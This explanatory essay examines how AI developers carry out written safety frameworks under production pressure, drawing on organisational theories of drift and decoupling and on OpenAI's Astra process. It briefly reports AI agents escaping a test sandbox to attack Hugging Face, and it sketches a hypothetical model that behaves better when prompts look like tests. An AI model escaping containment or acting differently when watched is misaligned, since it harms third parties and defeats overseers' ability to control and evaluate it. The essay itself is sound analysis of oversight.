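# How Institutions Carry Out Written AI Governance Procedures Under Pressure

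## What the written procedures require, and the terms used to study them

A frontier safety framework is a document published by a developer of advanced AI models. It sets out the capabilities or risks the developer watches for, and the tests, safeguards and decisions that follow when a model shows them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates such models, proposed the idea in 2023, and a company published the first one that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

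Whether a company follows its AI governance framework when a rival is about to launch, or when it has already given investors a release date, depends mostly on how the company works as an organisation. Hospitals, airlines and regulators have worked under written safety rules for much longer than AI developers have, and most of the evidence on how people follow such rules under pressure comes from them. Judging how far that evidence applies to AI developers requires knowing what their documents ask people to do.

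### One framework, step by step

OpenAI is a convenient example because its model Astra went through most of the steps in public in 2026. The company has two overlapping documents. The older, the *Preparedness Framework*, dates from December 2023 and reached its second version in April 2025. OpenAI (2026) published the newer, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May to show how it meets Californian and European law. The older document is under revision, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so some details may change.

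The sequence starts with a capability threshold, which is a description, written in advance, of something a model could do that would make severe harm more likely. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented routes. The governance framework has three tiers, and its upper two for biological and chemical weapons repeat the High and Critical definitions almost word for word. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the top tier if it can use tools to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a stated goal. OpenAI's example of severe harm is a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths,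 or to $1 billion in losses, in a single incident.

The model is then evaluated. Nobody can safely test whether a model would help to start an epidemic, so testers run substitute tasks and decide beforehand which scores would indicate that the model may have crossed a threshold. A low score can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score is not enough to confirm one, so OpenAI then looks to further evidence such as expert red-teaming (specialists trying to draw harmful behaviour out of the model) and outside evaluations. Who does this testing is currently in dispute. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

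Somebody must then classify the model, and no formula determines the result. OpenAI's governance framework describes the determination as a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". In August 2026, for example, the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity for Astra but had not yet classified the model there, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, after more evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model was the first to meet the threshold.

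The classification determines which safeguards the company must apply and when. A High model needs them before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development, even if no one plans to release it. For Astra, the measures included isolated test environments, restricted network access, extra monitoring and encryption of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). OpenAI paused work on the model that did not meet the stricter security requirements.

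OpenAI's sign-off has three levels. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews whether the safeguards are sufficient and recommends whether to approve deployment, test further or strengthen the safeguards. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects that recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The advisory group therefore has no veto, and executives who are also responsible for revenue and launch dates make the final decision.

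The last step is to decide whether to release, restrict or pause. If the remaining risk is above acceptable levels, the governance framework forbids deployment until further safeguards reduce it. If the company judges the risk acceptable, it must record its reasoning, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a safety review when a model moves from research to employee use, and again when it moves to outside customers. The post also says the company has paused internal training and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra.

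Other companies' frameworks share many of these elements, but not all of them. Of the twelve that METR compared, nine set capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting deployment, and eight state conditions for halting development.

### Where pressure can act

Almost every step leaves some discretion to people who may be in a hurry. For example, the governance framework requires evaluations before deployment but has no rule on how long before. A company could set the launch date first, give the testers whatever days are left, and still comply.

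There is also no minimum length or effort for the tests. OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, since better tools and techniques may later draw out more. Testers who stop early will therefore tend to underestimate what the model can do. Since lower measured capability makes it easier for a model to pass, a rushed evaluation is biased towards release, even when everyone involved is honest.

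OpenAI's text is most cautious about unclear results. The company writes that it has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. As a rule, this would put the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead. But the company gives it as an example of what it has done and doesn't promise to do it every time, and the holistic judgment quoted above still governs the case. In August, Astra had not yet been classified as Critical, but some of the work was paused.

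Exceptions are harder to find. The governance framework has no waiver clause and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of deployment decisions. Leadership may hardly need a formal waiver, since it can reject the advisory group's recommendation. The news site AiNews also describes a clause on competition in the second version of the Preparedness Framework, with the condition that OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than the industry norm. OpenAI writes in its November post that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. This may be loose wording for a general audience, but taken literally it leaves open whether the group sees every case.

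A fast release schedule can remove a duty. OpenAI has committed to reviewing every six months whether the published safety report on its most capable models needs an update, but it will not consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.

If OpenAI finds a requirement inconvenient, it can change the governance framework instead of breaking it. The advisory group, the heads of safety systems and of preparedness, the security and compliance chiefs, the general counsel and executive leadership may propose changes. The legal department oversees the process and determines which updates are required. Material changes go to the board committee and to the board of the company's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", and OpenAI publishes a list of changes within 30 days after the update. Changes can make the rules stricter or looser, and OpenAI presents its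 current rewrite as a tightening. Outsiders can only tell which by comparing versions.

### What makes the documents binding

Until recently, a framework was company policy, and a company that ignored it risked little more than embarrassment. Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has made compliance a legal duty for large developers. The statute, as METR quotes it, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework.

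Developers still write their own commitments. The passages METR quotes require a company to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds, but the company chooses the thresholds. This probably gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague commitments, since precise ones are easier to breach. Whether a commitment is legally binding may also depend on which document contains it. OpenAI names the governance framework as its framework under the Californian law and describes the Preparedness Framework as covering, among other things, practices that go beyond legal requirements. If that division holds, its more ambitious commitments remain company policy.

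Enforcement has barely begun. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the new law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputes the allegation, and Nolan (2026) put the potential fines in the millions of dollars. The governance framework also serves as OpenAI's public summary under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and the company commits to drawing up a remediation plan if it finds it has not followed the Code.

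General laws also apply to these companies. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes in its caption. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

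### The vocabulary

Research on organisations has its own terms for how written rules relate to daily work, and a restaurant kitchen can illustrate nearly all of them. Suppose a restaurant has a written rule that whoever opens up in the morning must log the cold room's temperature, and that no chicken may leave the room until the log shows 5°C or less. The rule is the *procedure*, what people are required to do in writing, and what the staff do on a particular morning is the *practice*. *Compliance* means doing what the procedure requires when it requires it, so a reading taken at noon fails to comply even if the temperature is fine. The cold-room door is a *gate*, a point that nothing may pass until a stated test or sign-off is complete. OpenAI's safety review before employees may use a model is another gate. In AI development, the equivalent of the kitchen's rule is the frontier safety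 framework.

A *routine* is a repeated pattern of action through which an organisation gets a task done. When a kitchen opens, for example, one person unlocks the door, another reads the thermometer, and the cook glances at the log before starting on the chicken. A manager can rewrite a procedure in an afternoon, but changing a routine takes longer because several people have to change what they do together.

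*Production pressure* is the pressure that schedules, revenue or rivals put on people who also have safety duties. For example, a cook who should read the thermometer at opening time also has to make the sauce before a coach party arrives at eleven. Over some months, the reading moves to mid-morning and then to whenever somebody remembers. This is *drift*, a gradual departure of practice from procedure that nobody decided on as a whole.

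The sociologist Diane Vaughan's term *normalisation of deviance* describes how people stop seeing a warning sign as a warning. The thermometer shows 7°C, the restaurant serves the chicken anyway, and no customer falls ill. After a season of this, the staff think 7°C is normal for the cold room. *Decoupling* means that a formal policy exists for outside approval while daily work goes on without it. The staff fill in the whole week's log on Friday for the health inspector and cook as they please.

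A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck or a late defence. For example, a waiter smells something wrong with a dish and takes it back before the customer has touched it. *Organisational learning* is a lasting change in an organisation's routines that comes from its own experience or somebody else's. The restaurant has learned in this sense if the owner then fits an alarm to the cold room and cooks who join years later still respond to it. A stern talk that everyone forgets within months does not qualify.

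Now suppose the thermometer breaks, so there is no temperature reading. The *burden of proof* determines whether the cook who wants to serve the chicken must show that it stayed cold, or the colleague who wants to throw it away must show that it did not. Without a reading, neither can do so, and the chicken is thrown away if the burden is on the cook and served if it is on the colleague.

The last term, *high-reliability organisation*, refers to an organisation that runs hazardous operations for long periods with far fewer serious accidents than would be expected given the hazards. A familiar example is an air traffic control centre that manages crowded airspace for years without a collision.

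### Following the procedure and being safe

Compliance with a procedure does not guarantee protection. The kitchen staff may skip the temperature reading, or they may take it every morning from a thermometer in the coldest corner of the refrigerator while the chicken spoils by the door. Customers fall ill either way, but the remedies differ. Skipped readings require more staff, more time or closer supervision, whereas a badly placed thermometer requires a better procedure, since stricter enforcement of the existing one would not help.

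It can be hard to tell from outside whether an AI developer's procedures were inadequate or were not followed. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded in November that sandboxing, the isolation of a model inside a restricted computing environment, is not enough on its own to contain highly capable models. On that account, the protection was inadequate even as designed. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI had assured the public of strict control and constant oversight during testing, and then ignored or missed signs that its agents were already escaping. That would be a gap between stated procedure and practice, though both accounts could be true.

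The attack also shows that the required checks can come too late. The governance framework requires evaluations before deployment, but these agents did their damage during testing, so a perfect record on release decisions would not have prevented it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for an earlier check, in which any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) could continue only with structured safety documentation. OpenAI said it was still working on the framework that would make this a rule.

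## Theories of why practice departs from the written rule

Suppose an AI developer's procedure requires three weeks of evaluation before each new model is released. Automated tests fill the first week, expert red-teaming the second and outside testing the third, and then a safety committee reads the results and signs a form. On the first morning of one evaluation, a rival announces that it will launch a comparable model in a week. The developer releases its model on day eight, with a signed form on file.

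The developer is invented, but social scientists have several explanations for episodes like this one. The explanations differ on whether anyone that week thought they were breaking a rule and on what would make the next evaluation run its full length.

### Cheating as a calculation

The most familiar explanation is that management decided to cheat. Executives compare the gain from skipping a rule with the penalty multiplied by the probability of getting caught, and skip the rule when the gain is larger. If shortening a three-week evaluation to release a product two weeks earlier is worth $20 million, and the chance of detection is one in ten, only a penalty above $200 million would deter them. Fines in the millions, the range Nolan gave for potential penalties in the dispute over California's law, would not be enough. The penalty can also include lost customers, which may well matter more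 than the fine.

This explanation assumes that someone knows the rule, knows the company is breaking it and would prefer that outsiders not find out. If it is right, compliance should rise when fines or inspections do, and departures should be most common where the gain is large and detection is unlikely. It is also easy to act on, since a legislature can raise the fine (*F*) and a regulator can raise the chance of detection (*p*). Its weak point is that it assumes a single decision-maker who knows every term in the calculation. In most companies, different people know what the red team has left undone and what two weeks of sales are worth.

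### How a shortcut becomes the usual way of working

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Cyert and March described a company as a coalition of groups whose goals conflict, such as sales staff who want an early launch and testers who want more time. Nobody ever settles the conflict for good. Each group works on its own part of the problem, and each goal has a level that counts as good enough. People attend to one goal at a time, usually the one that has just fallen short, which Cyert and March called sequential attention to goals. This allows a company to hold two incompatible goals for years without considering them together.

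When an organisation is missing a goal, people first look for a remedy close to the symptom and to what the organisation already does, and they stop at the first one that seems good enough. If nothing nearby works, they turn to groups too weak to protect their own time or budget. In the invented week, the rival's announcement makes the launch date the goal at risk. The company met its safety target last quarter, so nobody revisits it. Someone proposes running the red team alongside the automated tests and reusing the outside testers' results from the previous model. This is easy to think of because it changes the existing plan only slightly. Nobody suggests letting the rival go first. If the model misbehaves a month later, safety becomes the goal the company is missing, and it adds tests.

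If this theory is right, evaluation effort should rise and fall with events, and the minutes of the launch meeting should contain no comparison of risk with revenue, because nobody made one. The natural remedy is slack, meaning more resources than the work needs. With spare testers and a launch date that can move, the two goals conflict less often. The theory is still in use. *Decision making and problem solving in organizations* (Audia, Laureiro Martinez and Newark, 2024) collects recent extensions of it, including work on how goals trigger decisions.

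Sequential attention explains the first short evaluation better than the fifth, which may happen when no rival is launching anything. Feldman and Pentland, in *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change* (2003), distinguished two aspects of a routine. The *ostensive* aspect is the general idea of the routine that people share, such as what testers mean by "an evaluation". The *performative* aspect is what particular people do on particular days. People use the idea to guide each performance and account for it afterwards, and their performances maintain or change the idea. The written procedure is separate from both aspects, and people may or may not consult it.

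After the fast launch, the team remembers an evaluation that took a week and produced a signed form. When the next model arrives, a manager plans "an evaluation like the last one", and a tester who joined in between learns that version as normal. By the fifth model, the three-week evaluation exists only in the document. Investigators would find that the testers' accounts match the computer logs but not the procedure. Rewriting the document would not help much, since nobody was working from it. The team would have to run the longer evaluation together several times before that was what they meant by "evaluation".

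Feldman and Pentland's theory does not predict which way a routine will change. A tester's new check can spread by the same mechanism and make evaluations stricter. Feldman, Pentland and colleagues (2016) note that much of this research relies on ethnographic fieldwork, in which researchers watch people at work for long periods. Fieldwork can show in detail how a routine changed, but it is a poor way to estimate how often routines change for the worse.

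### Drift towards an accident

Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk for decades at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, thought that the direction in which practice departs from the written rule was predictable. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes all the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. Crossing the first bankrupts the company, crossing the second makes the workload more than people will accept, and crossing the third, the boundary of acceptable performance, may cause an accident.

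Within this space, people vary how they work from day to day as local conditions change. Rasmussen compared these small variations to the random motion of gas molecules. On their own they would have no overall direction, but two steady pressures act on them. Management pushes work away from the economic boundary by asking for efficiency, and workers move it away from the workload boundary by finding easier methods. Both pressures point towards the boundary of acceptable performance, so work will very likely migrate there. A safety campaign pushes the other way, but only while someone keeps it up.

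People fail to notice that they are drifting towards an accident because hazardous systems usually have several layers of defence. If someone breaches one layer, the others hold and nothing visible happens. How far one person can safely depart from a procedure therefore depends on whether colleagues in other departments have weakened their own layers, which that person usually can't see. Rasmussen's example was the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. The people responsible for the vessel's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable had each made decisions to save time or money, and none of them could see how those decisions combined.

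In a hypothetical case, an evaluation team cuts its red-teaming short because it expects the monitoring team to catch misuse after release. The monitoring team has already halved its night shift because it expects the evaluation to screen out dangerous models. Either cut might be safe if the other team had kept its defence intact, but neither team knows the combined effect.

Rasmussen expected the same pressures to erode wider margins too. If the company lengthened the evaluation to four weeks, those pressures would shorten it again. He preferred to identify the boundary of safe operation, make it visible to the people who work near it and let them practise there. He thought working close to a known boundary might even be safer than demanding a large margin, which tends to erode unpredictably.

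This advice is hard to follow in AI development. Engineers can calculate how much water on the car deck will capsize a ferry, but nobody can make a comparable calculation for a model's dangerous capabilities. OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt to draw out those capabilities as a lower bound. A company could still show the executive who sets the launch date which tests the team has not yet run. That would make the departure from procedure visible, although nobody would know where the real boundary is.

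Rasmussen drew on court reports from Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl, which he read as showing organisations migrating towards disaster under competitive pressure. These cases can show that migration happens, but not how often it ends badly, because a chemical plant that cut the same corners and never exploded would have produced no court report.

Scott Snook, a US Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, described a form of drift that can occur without commercial pressure. His book *Friendly Fire* (2000) examines a 1994 accident in which two American fighter jets shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 peacekeepers. Snook called the mechanism practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". The trade magazine ISHN quotes the definition with "local practice" instead of "practice", which is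 useful because the gap opens separately in each unit.

In one theory, planners write rules for the most demanding situation, in which several units depend on one another from minute to minute. On most days the units depend on one another less, so the full rules seem excessive. Each unit adapts them to its own tasks, the adaptations work, and newcomers learn them as the normal way. When the units do have to act together, each follows its own habits while assuming that the others are following the original rules. Over Iraq, for example, the helicopters and the fighters were on different radio frequencies.

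Suppose the evaluation team in the invented company routinely sends the committee a "preliminary pass" and finishes the tests afterwards. This has done no harm because launches have always slipped by a few weeks. The committee has stopped asking for the final report because it never differed from the preliminary one. When the rival's announcement fixes the launch date, the testers assume the committee will wait for the final report, while the committee assumes a pass means the tests are finished. Both groups formed these dangerous habits when nobody was in a hurry. Asking each team separately to describe the hand-over would probably have revealed the mismatch, and a joint rehearsal certainly could have.

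Leveson, Allen and Storey offer a rival explanation of the shootdown in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*. Their method treats accidents as inadequate control over safety at each level of an organisation, which shifts attention from the units that drifted to the people above them whose job was to notice the drift. In the invented company, an investigator using this method would ask who was responsible for checking that "pass" meant the same thing on both sides.

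### Warnings that become normal

In both Rasmussen's and Snook's accounts, practice moves away from the rule without any formal decision. Diane Vaughan described a more formal process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke up in 1986. She first thought that managers had broken safety rules to keep to the schedule, but came to think that they had largely followed them. The engineers and managers had accepted growing signs of danger through the official review process and had written down their reasons.

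Her sequence starts with a signal of possible danger, which the group formally recognises as a problem. The group analyses it, finds technical reasons to think the risk acceptable and records that conclusion. The next flight goes well. The anomaly is now part of the expected range, and the group measures the next, slightly worse signal only against that new range. Two features of large organisations contribute to this process. People who have worked under tight schedules for years come to see the necessary compromises as ordinary good practice. Reports also get shorter as they move up the hierarchy, so senior managers read the conclusion without the doubts behind it.

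An AI developer could drift from its written procedure without hiding any documents. Suppose that two years ago the committee approved a seventeen-day evaluation because some tests duplicated others. That model caused no trouble, so a twelve-day evaluation for the next one needed only a short note. A seven-day evaluation is then one more step, and the note explaining it cites the two earlier approvals. Test results can be treated the same way, so that a method of bypassing the model's safeguards that once delayed a release becomes a "known issue" with a standard paragraph in the report. The committee members probably could not see how far the company had moved, because they compare each case with the last, but an outsider who read the whole file in order alongside the original procedure could.

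Vaughan's theory is hard to use before an accident. Afterwards, a historian knows which warning mattered and can trace it back through the files, but at the time it was mixed in with many others that turned out to mean nothing. Relaxing a rule after good experience can also be sensible, because some rules are too cautious. The sequence of approvals looks the same whether the change is sensible or dangerous, so somebody has to examine whether the good outcomes were evidence of safety or luck.

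### Policies written for outsiders

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, questioned the assumption in all these theories of drift that someone once meant the procedure to guide the work. In their account, modern societies come to expect any respectable organisation to have certain offices, programmes and policies. An organisation that adopts them gains legitimacy and resources, which help it survive whether or not the policies do any good.

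Policies conflict with the work because their rules are general, the work is full of particular cases, and following every rule would be expensive. Close inspection would only create a public record of the mismatch, so organisations decouple policy from practice. Managers leave technical work to professionals and avoid inspecting it closely, state goals vaguely, and measure activity instead of results. Meyer and Rowan's examples include hospitals that treat patients without tracking how many they cure.

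They considered more honest alternatives and thought each had a drawback. An organisation that refused to adopt the expected policies would lose outside support. Admitting that the policies don't fit the work would damage its legitimacy, and so would promising reform, since that concedes that the present arrangements are inadequate. OpenAI's current rewrite of its Preparedness Framework could be an example of promising reform, though a company that had learned from an incident would also rewrite its rules.

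Decoupling depends on people assuming that their colleagues are doing their jobs properly, and on their being too tactful to check. Meyer and Rowan did not consider it fraud. In the invented company, the committee signs because competent testers have said that the evaluation is complete. Nobody asks how many hours the red team worked, because the question would sound like an accusation. The report describes the team's process at length and its findings only briefly. Meanwhile, the testers may be working through the night to get as much done as they can, because decoupled organisations often rely on committed people to make things work behind the scenes.

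The theory applies best where outsiders can't easily judge the product. Buyers can inspect a car, so efficiency largely decides which carmakers succeed. Schooling is harder to judge, so people rely instead on their confidence that a school follows the right procedures. An AI model seems to fit both cases. A customer can find out in an afternoon whether it writes good code, but has almost no way to tell whether it would help someone build a weapon. One would therefore expect the same company to manage coding performance tightly and to let its safety evaluations decouple from the written procedures.

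Meyer and Rowan also expected organisations in one industry to have similar formal structures but varied practices. The overlap METR found between AI companies' frameworks is consistent with this, but it would also appear if the companies had sensibly reached the same solutions to a common problem. Either way, similar documents are weak evidence of similar conduct. Learning about conduct requires looking at the work itself, and Meyer and Rowan expected organisations to resist this by turning inspections into ceremonies. An inspector who only reads signed forms sees the formal structure but not the work. Real inspection can also lower morale, because it shows people that their good faith is not taken for granted.

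### When a departure makes work safer

Many safety researchers think some gap between rule and practice is necessary. In *Working to rule, or working safely?* (2013), Hale and Borys reviewed the research since 1986 and found two opposed views of workplace rules. In the top-down view, experts work out the right way to do a job and impose it on fallible workers. The rules are fixed limits on choice, and a violation is bad behaviour that managers should suppress. In the bottom-up view, the workers are the experts. Rules are local and changeable, and much of a worker's skill is in adapting them to situations the rule-writer did not foresee.

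Rasmussen gave a practical argument for the bottom-up view. A rule usually covers one task in isolation, but workers handle several at once, so rules are in practice "never followed to the letter". Civil servants who want to bring an office to a halt can do so by following every rule exactly. Even in nuclear power stations, operators' violations often look rational given their workload and the time they have. After an accident, it is therefore easy to find someone who broke a rule and blame them for doing what everyone did every day.

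Imagine that on day three of the invented evaluation, a tester notices that the model behaves better whenever a prompt looks like a test. The procedure requires her to run four hundred more scripted prompts. She instead spends two days finding out how the model behaves when prompts look like real use, and the company learns more about its model than if she had complied. Her colleague skips the same four hundred prompts to make the launch date. Both have departed equally far from the procedure, so a simple count of violations would not show that she was responding to a hazard and he to a deadline.

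The number of rules can also matter. *Regulatory Overload* (Hale, Borys and Adams, 2011) cites studies of nuclear power and railways in which the volume of rules made them less effective. It argues that companies manage risk best when they feel that the problem is theirs, and so favours rules that state the desired outcome and leave the method to the company. The paper was published by the Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours lighter regulation, and it reports finding only limited empirical work on the effects at company level. AI developers already have this freedom because they write their own frameworks, so by the paper's reasoning their sense of ownership should be strong. But when safety is one goal among several and the company chooses the method, the safety margin is also more exposed to the pressures in Rasmussen's model.

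The bottom-up view has serious critics. Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, attacked Safety-II, a family of approaches that builds on similar ideas and is also known by names such as resilience engineering. Bohn (2013), in *Not flying by the book*, gave a counterexample from the Second World War, when air forces were introducing standard written procedures for flying but experienced pilots generally preferred their own skill and judgement. Bohn concluded that standard procedures, properly implemented, were unambiguously superior, and that many people died because adoption was slow. The worst case was probably the German Luftwaffe, whose new pilots had accidents at a rate far above 100 percent a year.

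How far that lesson applies to AI developers depends on how good their procedures are. Pilots had flown the same manoeuvres thousands of times, so their standard procedures were based on a great deal of experience. A developer may run only a handful of major evaluations a year, each on a model unlike the last. Its procedure deserves less trust than a landing checklist, but its testers' judgement also deserves less trust than a pilot's, because they have had little practice too.

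In a companion paper, Hale and Borys tried to combine parts of both views by making the monitoring and adaptation of rules central to rule management. People report where a rule does not fit, and the organisation changes it. Under this approach, the tester in the invented company could abandon the script if she recorded her reason and someone with no stake in the launch date agreed. The colleague who wanted to skip the prompts to keep to the schedule would also have to record that reason.

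### Telling the explanations apart

The table lists what each explanation implies. Some entries are inferences, because most of the original texts explain how departures arise but do not propose a test.

| Explanation | Do people know they are deviating? | Evidence that would reveal it | Remedy that should work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cheating | Yes, and they hide it | Concealed or altered records; better compliance when fines or inspections increase | Higher penalties and better detection |
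| Sequential attention to goals | Partly; nobody considers safety and schedule together | Testing shrinks when a launch is late and grows again after an incident | Slack in staff and dates |
| Changing routines | Often not; the short version is what "an evaluation" now means | Staff accounts and logs that match each other but not the document | Redesigning the routine and practising it together |
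| Migration towards a boundary | They know their own shortcuts but not the combined effect | Several defences that different departments weakened over the same period | Visible boundaries; slack, until the same pressures use it up |
| Practical drift | Each unit knows its own habits and assumes that others follow the rule | Two units that describe the same hand-over differently | Joint rehearsals and simpler rules for hand-overs |
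| Normalisation of deviance | No; they believe that they are complying | A series of written approvals, each a little looser than the last | Independent checks against the original standard |
| Decoupling | Some do, but tact keeps them from asking | Complete paperwork with little information about results | Independent checks of the work itself |
| Skilled adaptation | Yes, and they will explain why | Departures that follow from the hazard and give results at least as good | Redesigned rules with a quick way to change them |

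A remedy that suits one explanation can do harm under another. Heavy penalties make sense against an executive who is calculating with *G*, *p* and *F*. They would do little to change a committee that sincerely believes it has complied, and they could make practical drift worse, because testers who fear punishment will stop telling anyone about their local habits. Slack helps a company whose goals keep conflicting, but Snook's units drifted under little pressure, and a calculating executive would just launch earlier. Independent checks appear useful under most of the explanations, but the checker has to compare successive approvals to notice them loosening, and visit more than one team to notice mismatches between teams.

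An outsider trying to learn what happened at the invented company could start with the evaluations it ran when no rival was about to launch. If those also took about a week, the rival's announcement explains little, and a changed routine or a series of approvals becomes more likely. If they took the full three weeks, pressure probably mattered, but the outsider still could not tell cheating from sequential attention, since both produce short evaluations when money is at stake. What the executives told their board would help distinguish the two. Executives who had weighed the penalty would have a reason to say that testing was complete, whereas those who never thought about safety that week may openly report that the team finished in seven days.

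The right explanation can also change over time. An executive may knowingly cut the first evaluation short and try to hide it. Three years later, that executive has left, most of the testers have never seen an evaluation last longer than a week, and the committee approves short evaluations without concern. A large fine might have prevented the first short evaluation, but it may be less effective by the third year because the people it would threaten do not think they are doing anything wrong.

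## Quantitative models of overload and of a clean safety record

Rasmussen expected work to migrate towards the boundary of safe performance, but his model isn't quantitative, so a manager can't use it to work out whether a ten-week rush does lasting damage or how much spare staff time would prevent it. System dynamics, a modelling method developed at MIT, lets a modeller pose such questions quantitatively. The modeller describes an organisation as *stocks*, which accumulate (a backlog, for example), and *flows*, which fill or drain them. Stocks and flows affect one another in loops. A balancing loop counteracts a change, as when a growing backlog makes people work faster. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change, as when tired people make mistakes that add to the backlog.

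Three such models, published in 2001 and 2002, deal with people who have more work than time.

### When the standard follows the practice

*Cutting Corners and Working Overtime* (Oliva and Sterman, 2001) examines why service quality keeps falling. Oliva and Sterman suspected three features of service work. Staff produce a service while the customer waits, so they can't build up stock in quiet weeks. The quality of a service is hard to see. Services also depend on staff, whom a company can't hire and train quickly.

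When demand exceeds capacity, staff can quickly relieve the pressure by working longer hours or spending less time on each task. Both responses are balancing loops. The damage happens more slowly, as people's idea of how long a task should take moves towards the time they have recently been spending on it. Once that standard has fallen, there no longer seems to be a staff shortage or a reason to hire. Oliva and Sterman calibrated their model on a British bank's consumer-lending centre, using statistical estimates, interviews, observation and the bank's records. They found that a temporary imbalance between demand and capacity could permanently lower the standard of service.

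In an invented example of overload, ten reviewers at an AI developer check the environments in which models will train. Together they have 400 hours a week, and a full review takes 8 hours, so they can review 50 environments a week. Then the number of new environments arriving each week rises to 65. Real teams also become overloaded, as happened with Anthropic's review of training environments.

Spending the full 8 hours on each item would take 520 hours a week, or a 52-hour week for every reviewer. Without overtime, the queue would grow by 15 items a week and reach 150 after ten weeks, which any manager would notice. The reviewers instead clear all 65 items by spending about 6.15 hours (400/65) on each. Because the queue stays empty, nobody notices that each review is about an hour and fifty minutes short.

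Suppose the accepted standard closes a fifth of its gap to practice each week. The gap starts at 1.85 hours and shrinks to four-fifths of its size every week, so after *n* weeks the standard is

6.15 + 1.85 × 0.8ⁿ hours.

That gives 7.6 hours per review after one week, 6.8 after five and about 6.35 after ten. The inflow now drops back to 50. At 6.35 hours each, these 50 reviews take 318 hours, and the team seems to have 82 hours to spare.

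The old standard does not return, because nothing in the example raises it. Reviewers now spend 6.35 hours on an item, and that has become the standard, so there is no gap to correct. A manager who sees the 82 spare hours may well move two reviewers to another team. The remaining 320 hours are enough for 50 items at the new standard, but if the inflow reaches 65 again, each item gets 4.9 hours.

The result depends on the assumed rate of adjustment. If the standard closed only a twentieth of the gap each week, it would still be above 7.2 hours when the surge ended. An enforced written minimum could keep the standard from falling at all, but a visible queue would form. The model doesn't show whether the shorter review is a worse one. Reviewers may have dropped a pointless step, or they may have stopped opening the files that usually contain faults. The company could find out by planting known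 faults in some items and comparing how many the reviewers catch before and after the surge.

### Working harder at the expense of improvement

Staff could also use the 82 spare hours to build better tools, such as a script that finds the most common faults before a reviewer opens the file. The script would help most during the surge, when nobody has time to write it.

Repenning and Sterman (2002), in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, studied this problem in a division of an American carmaker that designed and made electronic components. Their model separates defects, such as a faulty circuit board, from the process problems that keep causing them, such as a blunt cutting tool. Net output is gross output minus new defects plus repaired defects. Sharpening the tool prevents many faulty boards, whereas repairing a defect recovers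 only one.

When output falls short of the target, people can work harder, repair more defects or remove process problems. Any of these will eventually close the gap, but the first two help immediately, while removing process problems can take months or years to show results. All three also draw on the same working hours. A worker who skips maintenance to meet today's target leaves more process problems in place. These cause more defects, the gap widens, and the worker has a stronger reason to skip maintenance again tomorrow. Repenning and Sterman call this reinforcing loop the capability trap. The loop can also help the company, since fewer problems mean fewer defects and more free time to remove the next problem.

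The first cuts to maintenance usually look harmless. Suppose a plant fixes ten process problems a month while six new ones appear. If it cuts maintenance and fixes only seven, it still improves every month, but more slowly. Managers conclude that they had been overdoing maintenance and cut again, to five. Now problems accumulate, but the extra defects may not show for months. By then the company has changed its products and half its suppliers, so hardly anyone will trace the defects back to the cut.

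When managers think workers are lazy and put pressure on them, the workers quietly drop maintenance and training, and output rises. The managers are misled into seeing this as confirmation that the workers had been slacking. One project manager whose part of a project was late had to phone his boss every hour with a status report. His team was already working around the clock, but when it soon solved the problem, the boss presumably concluded that the calls had worked.

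The carmaker's experience with gates is especially relevant to AI developers. Its new product development process included a "wall of innovation", a point that no design could pass until every technology in it was proven and documented. The first project to use the process had a deadline, many unproven technologies and computers too weak for the new design software. One engineer recalled that "we crashed through the wall of innovation and never looked back". Projects also had to pass formal reviews between phases, and engineers often reported phases as complete when they were not. They called the weekly progress meeting the "liar's club". Yet the people interviewed did not dispute that the process was good, and one engineer said he would like to work some day on a project that followed it.

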